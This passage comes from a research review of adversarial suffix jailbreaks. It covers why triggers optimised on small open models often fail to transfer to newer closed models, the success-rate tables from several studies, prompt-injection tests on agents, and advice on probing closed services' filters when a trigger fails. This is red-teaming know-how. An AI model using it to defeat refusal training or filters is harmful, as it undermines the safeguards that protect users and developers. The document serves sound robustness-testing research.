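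The evidence for a single process is therefore good but incomplete. Interventions support the roles of the refusal direction and the connection from suffix to template tokens. The evidence that stronger push and stronger hijacking make a trigger work on more prompts is mainly correlational. A more direct test would leave the suffix's attention unchanged and restore refusal activation to its level without the suffix. If the model then refused on most prompts, that would suggest hijacking works mainly by lowering refusal activation.

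The models are also small. Ball and colleagues used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and Ben-Tov and colleagues did most of their analysis on one with 2 billion. There is evidence for the refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the explanations of why suffixes generalise lack evidence at that scale.

### Choosing held-out prompts by refusal activation

Two held-out sets can cover the same topics in the same proportions and still differ in how strongly their prompts activate refusal. In this invented example, a tester has divided prompts into three equal groups by refusal connectivity and tried one trigger on each:

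| Refusal connectivity | Success rate | Share of set 1 | Share of set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Middle | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| High | 15% | 10% | 60% |
| Overall success rate | | 73.5% | 36% |

The same trigger on the same model succeeds twice as often on prompt set 1 as on set 2. If the search prompts resemble set 1 and the held-out prompts resemble set 2, this difference can look like overfitting.

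A tester with access to the model's activations can guard against this when dividing the prompts:

1. Compute the refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts that are in none of the search, validation or held-out sets.
2. Run each candidate prompt once without a trigger and record its refusal connectivity.
3. Within each topic, sort the prompts into low, middle and high groups, and draw all three sets from every group.
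4. Report the success rate for each group as well as the overall rate.

The groups need to be large enough to compare. Splitting 120 held-out prompts three ways gives 40 per group, and a 50% success rate in one group then has a 95% interval of about 35% to 65%. The method will also help more on some models than others, since connectivity had no clear effect on Llama 3.2.

Refusal connectivity should be measured on the model under test. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 1-billion-parameter models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. When two models came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the random order of later training examples, their per-prompt success rates had a correlation of 0.984. When they came from separate runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. A prompt that is easy on one model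 may therefore be harder on another, even if both had the same training data. Nobody outside the company can read a closed model's activations, and refusal connectivity measured on an open model is only a rough guide to which prompts are hard on the closed one.

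## Testing a trigger on other models

A held-out test on the source model changes only the prompts. If a tester also switches to another model, a low success rate could be due to either change. To separate them, the tester has to try the trigger on both sets of prompts on both models, with the same judge throughout and controls for each model. In this invented example, four triggers have the same success rate on held-out prompts on the target model, for different reasons:

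| Trigger | Source model, search prompts | Source model, held-out prompts | Target model, search prompts | Target model, held-out prompts | Likely reason for the last result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 15% | 80% | 12% | It overfitted the search prompts |
| B | 90% | 86% | 13% | 12% | It does not transfer to the target model |
| C | 90% | 45% | 24% | 12% | Both changes reduce success |
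| D | 14% | 13% | 13% | 12% | The search never found a strong trigger |

The last test alone would give the same result for all four. But trigger A is a serious problem for the target model's developer if the search prompts cover dangerous requests, while trigger B is mainly a problem for the source model's developer.

For trigger C, switching to the held-out prompts halves the success rate on both models, and switching to the target model cuts it by about 73% on both sets of prompts. Together, these two reductions account for the 12% success rate on the held-out prompts with the target model. A rate well below 12% would suggest that the held-out prompts are especially hard for the target model, perhaps because its developer trained it more heavily on those subjects.

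Published tests rarely cover all four combinations of original or new prompts with original or new models. In the two best-known studies of transfer, Zou and colleagues tried triggers on new models with new prompts, while Meade and colleagues tried them on new models with the prompts used to optimise them.

### The 2023 test on commercial models

Zou and colleagues prepared three suffixes, each optimised on 25 instructions. Two came from separate searches on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and the third from a search that added two Guanaco models. They tested the suffixes on 388 other AdvBench instructions, with these success rates:

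| Text added to the instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A plain request to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
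| Any of the above suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The suffix optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco raised the success rate over the plain request by 45.6 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 21.1 on GPT-4. On GPT-4, it did only 16 points better than adding "Sure, here's" to the request. On Claude 2, it succeeded on 7 of the 388 instructions, and trying every suffix added one more.

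The 86.6% is a combined rate for up to four attempts per instruction (the three suffixes and the joined version). The scoring for PaLM-2 was even more lenient, because a suffix counted as successful if any of eight replies complied. Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification.

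Every test in the table used both new prompts and a new model. The prompts alone can't explain the low success rate on Claude 2, since the same suffix worked on nearly half of them on GPT-3.5. But the table doesn't separate the GPT-3.5 failures due to the new prompts from those due to the change of model.

This was the first strong evidence that a trigger found on small open models could work on commercial ones. All five commercial models were replaced long ago, so the figures don't measure the risk today.

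### The reply from tests on open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the search on the same combinations of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicuna models, and the Vicuna and Guanaco models. They optimised three triggers for each combination and measured lift on 13 open models. They tested the triggers on the same 25 prompts used in the search, so new prompts could not have caused a failure.

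Average lift was close to zero on all six models aligned by preference optimisation (two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families), and the preprint reports exactly zero for three of them. Some triggers transferred to models without this training, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted the triggers even though it also lacked this training, so the type of alignment does not fully predict whether a model is vulnerable.

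They then searched for triggers using the preference-trained models themselves, individually and in pairs. None of the resulting triggers transferred consistently. Triggers optimised on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat and vice versa, although the two models differ mainly in size.

The 13B triggers' failure on the 7B model is weak evidence about transfer because, like trigger D in the example above, they had little effect on their own model, with an average lift of only 4 points. The 7B triggers' failure on the 13B model is more informative, since triggers for the 7B model averaged 38% on unseen prompts on that model in a separate experiment. Searching on both models together did not solve the problem, as two of the three resulting triggers produced no harmful replies from either model.

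Like GCG triggers, triggers from BEAST and AutoDAN (which evolves fluent text by repeated mutation) transferred inconsistently to other models, and did especially badly on preference-trained ones.

#### Why the two studies do not conflict

The studies by Zou and colleagues and by Meade and colleagues differ mainly in their target models. Zou and colleagues reported success on several open models, but did not report transfer results for Llama2-7B-Chat. Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with the same refusal-phrase check. They got similar results for Guanaco-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and the Vicuna models, but the same triggers did not transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

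The two studies also support different claims. One suffix that works on 47.4% of new instructions on GPT-3.5 shows that transfer can happen. Meade and colleagues asked whether GCG finds such triggers reliably (in most runs) and whether they transfer consistently (to most other models). They explicitly do not claim that transfer to preference-trained models is impossible. A trigger that works on 5 of 12 other models would not count as consistent, but it would still be useful to someone attacking one of those five.

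The preprint's title, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, did not make these limits clear. The 2025 journal version is titled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, and its abstract describes triggers as "not consistently transferable". The title probably changed because "universal" usually refers to working across prompts, while the negative finding concerns only transfer between models.

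### What predicts transfer

The target model seems to matter most. Wertheizer and colleagues ran GCG on 20 open source models, with a separate search for each of about 100 prompts per model. They then tried each suffix on other models with its original prompt. The same attacks gave very different results on two targets:

| Source of the suffixes | Successes on Mistral-7B | Successes on Llama-3-8B |
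|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| All 20 source models | 739 of 2,020 (36.6%) | 50 of 2,020 (2.5%) |

Suffixes from Llama-3 worked six times as often on Mistral as on Llama-3 itself, so a search that fails on its source model can still produce suffixes that succeed elsewhere. However, these raw success rates may include requests that Mistral would have answered without a suffix. Another target, NeuralChat, complied with 60% to 82% of the attacks from each source, which suggests that its safeguards were weak.

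Ball and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out prompts that the target model answered without a suffix. They found that suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2, which could mean that searching on a stricter model produces stronger suffixes. But Qwen was also more vulnerable than Llama 3.2 to suffixes optimised on the model itself, so it may just be an easier target. Testing suffixes from both models on a third would be a fairer way to compare their strength.

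#### Similar internal representations

Two models might share a weakness because they represent prompts in similar ways. Wertheizer and colleagues measured this similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another. CKA ranges from 0 for unrelated arrangements to 1 for matching ones.

Within model families, similarity on harmful prompts, measured by CKA, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with transfer success. Across families, the correlation was −0.34, so greater similarity was weakly associated with less transfer. Three other measures of similarity also correlated positively with transfer within families and negatively across them.

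The 0.91 correlation is less impressive than it looks, partly because it excludes Hermes-2. Including that model lowers the correlation to 0.78. Hermes-2 is a relative of Mistral, and its suffixes worked on 58% of prompts on the related model Zephyr, while Zephyr's suffixes worked on only 11% on Hermes-2. Wertheizer and colleagues also used similarity to decide which models belonged to a family. They placed Baichuan2 with the Llama models because its representations resemble theirs, although it isn't descended from Llama.

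Differences between targets could explain much of both correlations. Of the 26 pairs within families, 15 are between relatives of Mistral, which are almost identical by CKA and include the easy targets Mistral and NeuralChat. Another 10 are in the Llama group, whose models are slightly less similar to each other and include hard targets such as Llama-3. Similarity and transfer would then rise together even if one did not cause the other.

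Across families, the pattern is reversed. By another similarity measure, the Llama group is fairly similar to Qwen and Yi (0.72 to 0.84), while the Mistral group is much less similar to all three (0.08 to 0.14). If most of the easy targets are in the Mistral group, the least similar pairs will tend to show the most transfer.

Comparing sources on a single target removes this problem. On Mistral-7B, suffixes from the six related models succeeded in 225 of 620 attempts (36%), and suffixes from the 13 unrelated models succeeded in 437 of 1,300 (34%). The best source apart from Mistral itself was the unrelated Qwen-1.5-7B, at 47%. Similarity between source and target made little difference here, though the result may differ for other targets.

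Wertheizer and colleagues also trained models to make their representations of harmful prompts less similar to another model's. This reduced the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral from about 36% to 1%. But the training also directly encouraged refusal, and when they left out the part that reduces similarity, the success rate still fell to zero, though the model refused many more harmless requests. The experiment therefore does not show that shared representations cause transfer.

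#### Fine-tuning and training data

A trigger may not transfer between two models even when one is derived from the other. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defences against suffix attacks, reports that suffixes transferred much less well between a base model and a version adapted with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. A trigger that works on a published open model may therefore fail on a company's customised copy, so a tester should try it on the exact version in use.

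Of the three source models in *Snare*, Llama-3-8B produced the suffixes that transferred best to other architectures. In Wertheizer and colleagues' larger set of sources, suffixes from Llama-3 transferred slightly worse than average to Mistral. A ranking of source models on one set of targets may not apply to another.

A trigger may also transfer better if the model it was optimised on had trained on the target model's replies. Zou and colleagues suggested that their suffixes worked well on GPT models because Vicuna had trained on conversations with ChatGPT. In another comparison, suffixes from Llama models trained on Claude's replies had the highest average success on commercial models. If this explanation is right, the gain should be on Claude, but an average over several models can't show whether it was.

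### Tests from 2026

Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, repeated the test on 388 instructions with newer targets, using one plain GCG suffix optimised on Vicuna-7B with 50 instructions. *SALSA* allowed many more attempts, drawing 100 suffixes for each of 100 unseen AdvBench prompts. The suffixes came from a generator trained on GCG suffixes for Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, none of which were target models.

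| Test | Target model | Attempts per prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SlotGCG*, plain GCG | Vicuna-7B (source model) | 1 | 70.1% |
| *SlotGCG*, plain GCG | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 3.1% |
| *SlotGCG*, plain GCG | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | 1.3% |
| *SlotGCG*, plain GCG | GPT-4o | 1 | 0% |
| *SlotGCG*, plain GCG | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0% |
| *SALSA* | GPT-3.5 | 100 | 99% |
| *SALSA* | GPT-4o | 100 | 45% |
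| *SALSA* | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | 96% |
| *SALSA* | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1 | 5% |

The *SlotGCG* suffix worked on 70% of the instructions on its source model, so its failure on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro was mainly a failure to transfer between models. It had no successes in 388 attempts, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate at about 1% on each model.

One suffix is still a small sample, but Jeong and colleagues also tested seven variants of the attack, some of which spread the optimised tokens through the instruction. The variants succeeded 13% to 51% of the time on GPT-3.5, so the 3.1% for plain GCG greatly understated that model's vulnerability. Their highest success rates on the newer models were much lower, at 1.8% on GPT-4o and 6.7% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The true rates may be lower still, because the GPT-4 judge was lenient in the paper's other experiments. It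 counted 98% of plain GCG attacks on Qwen-2.5 as successes, while people counted 68%.

The 0% and 45% success rates on GPT-4o are compatible. With 100 attempts per prompt, a 45% success rate requires only 45 successful replies out of 10,000, or 0.45%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would be about 0.6%, which is consistent with the *SlotGCG* result. *SALSA* therefore shows that an attacker with many suffixes can often succeed, but not that any one suffix is universal on GPT-4o.

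On Llama-2-13B-Chat, success rose from 5% with one attempt to 48% with 15 and 96% with 100. Fifteen independent attempts with a 5% chance each would succeed at least once 54% of the time, close to the 48% observed, so most of the success comes from repeated attempts.

The choice of source models affected the result as well. With the same 100 attempts per prompt on GPT-4o, the older generator AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 1% of prompts in its default version and on 22% when its suffixes also came from searches on Vicuna and Guanaco.

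Evidence from agents supports the same conclusion. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. They used GCG to optimise the text before and after a fixed instruction. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email, so the results do not depend on a judge's interpretation of the reply.

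GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts on Qwen3-4B. Attacks optimised over several tasks carried over well to unseen tasks, but attacks from the small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues did reach a success rate of about 5% on GPT-5 with a different automated method, which writes readable instructions and refines them using the target's responses.

These tests suggest that a single GCG trigger from a small open model rarely works on newer closed models. None of the tests covers the strongest closed models of late 2026. There is also little evidence on large open models, since most of the open models tested have 14 billion parameters or fewer.

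### Why closed systems are hard to interpret

With an open model, a tester controls the exact input and reads the model's own reply. A closed service may add a hidden system prompt, screen the input, or screen the output. This is partly why Meade and colleagues did not use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to draw conclusions about transfer.

A filter can make a vulnerable model look robust. Jeong and colleagues tested one that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, as it does to most optimised suffixes. The filter reduced the success rate of all eight versions of the attack to zero without changing the model behind it. If a commercial service has such a filter, a 0% success rate may not show whether the trigger would have overcome the model's refusal training.

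Unannounced patches make comparisons over time unreliable. Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, so those companies could respond early. On GPT-3.5, the better of two suffixes optimised on Vicuna had a success rate of 34.3% in 2023, and the plain GCG suffix had a rate of 3.1% in 2026. The developer may have strengthened the model or its filters, but the two tests also used different suffixes, source models and judges. A filter that blocks every nonsense string probably doesn't explain the drop, since other optimised strings still worked on up to 51% of instructions.

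A success on a closed system is easier to interpret than a failure, because it shows that the trigger got past every safeguard in place that day. After a failure, a few extra controls can narrow down the cause:

- **The trigger on harmless questions.** If the service rejects these too, a filter is probably reacting to the string.
- **A random string of equal length on the same questions.** If the service accepts this but rejects the trigger, it may recognise that particular trigger.
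- **A newly found trigger alongside a published one.** If both work equally well on the source model but only the new one works on the service, a patch against the published trigger is a likely reason.
- **The same prompts through the developer interface and the consumer app.** Different results would point to the system prompt or the filters, provided that both use the same version of the model.

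The tester should run all of these on the same day and record the date and model version, because a developer can change any part of a closed system between tests.
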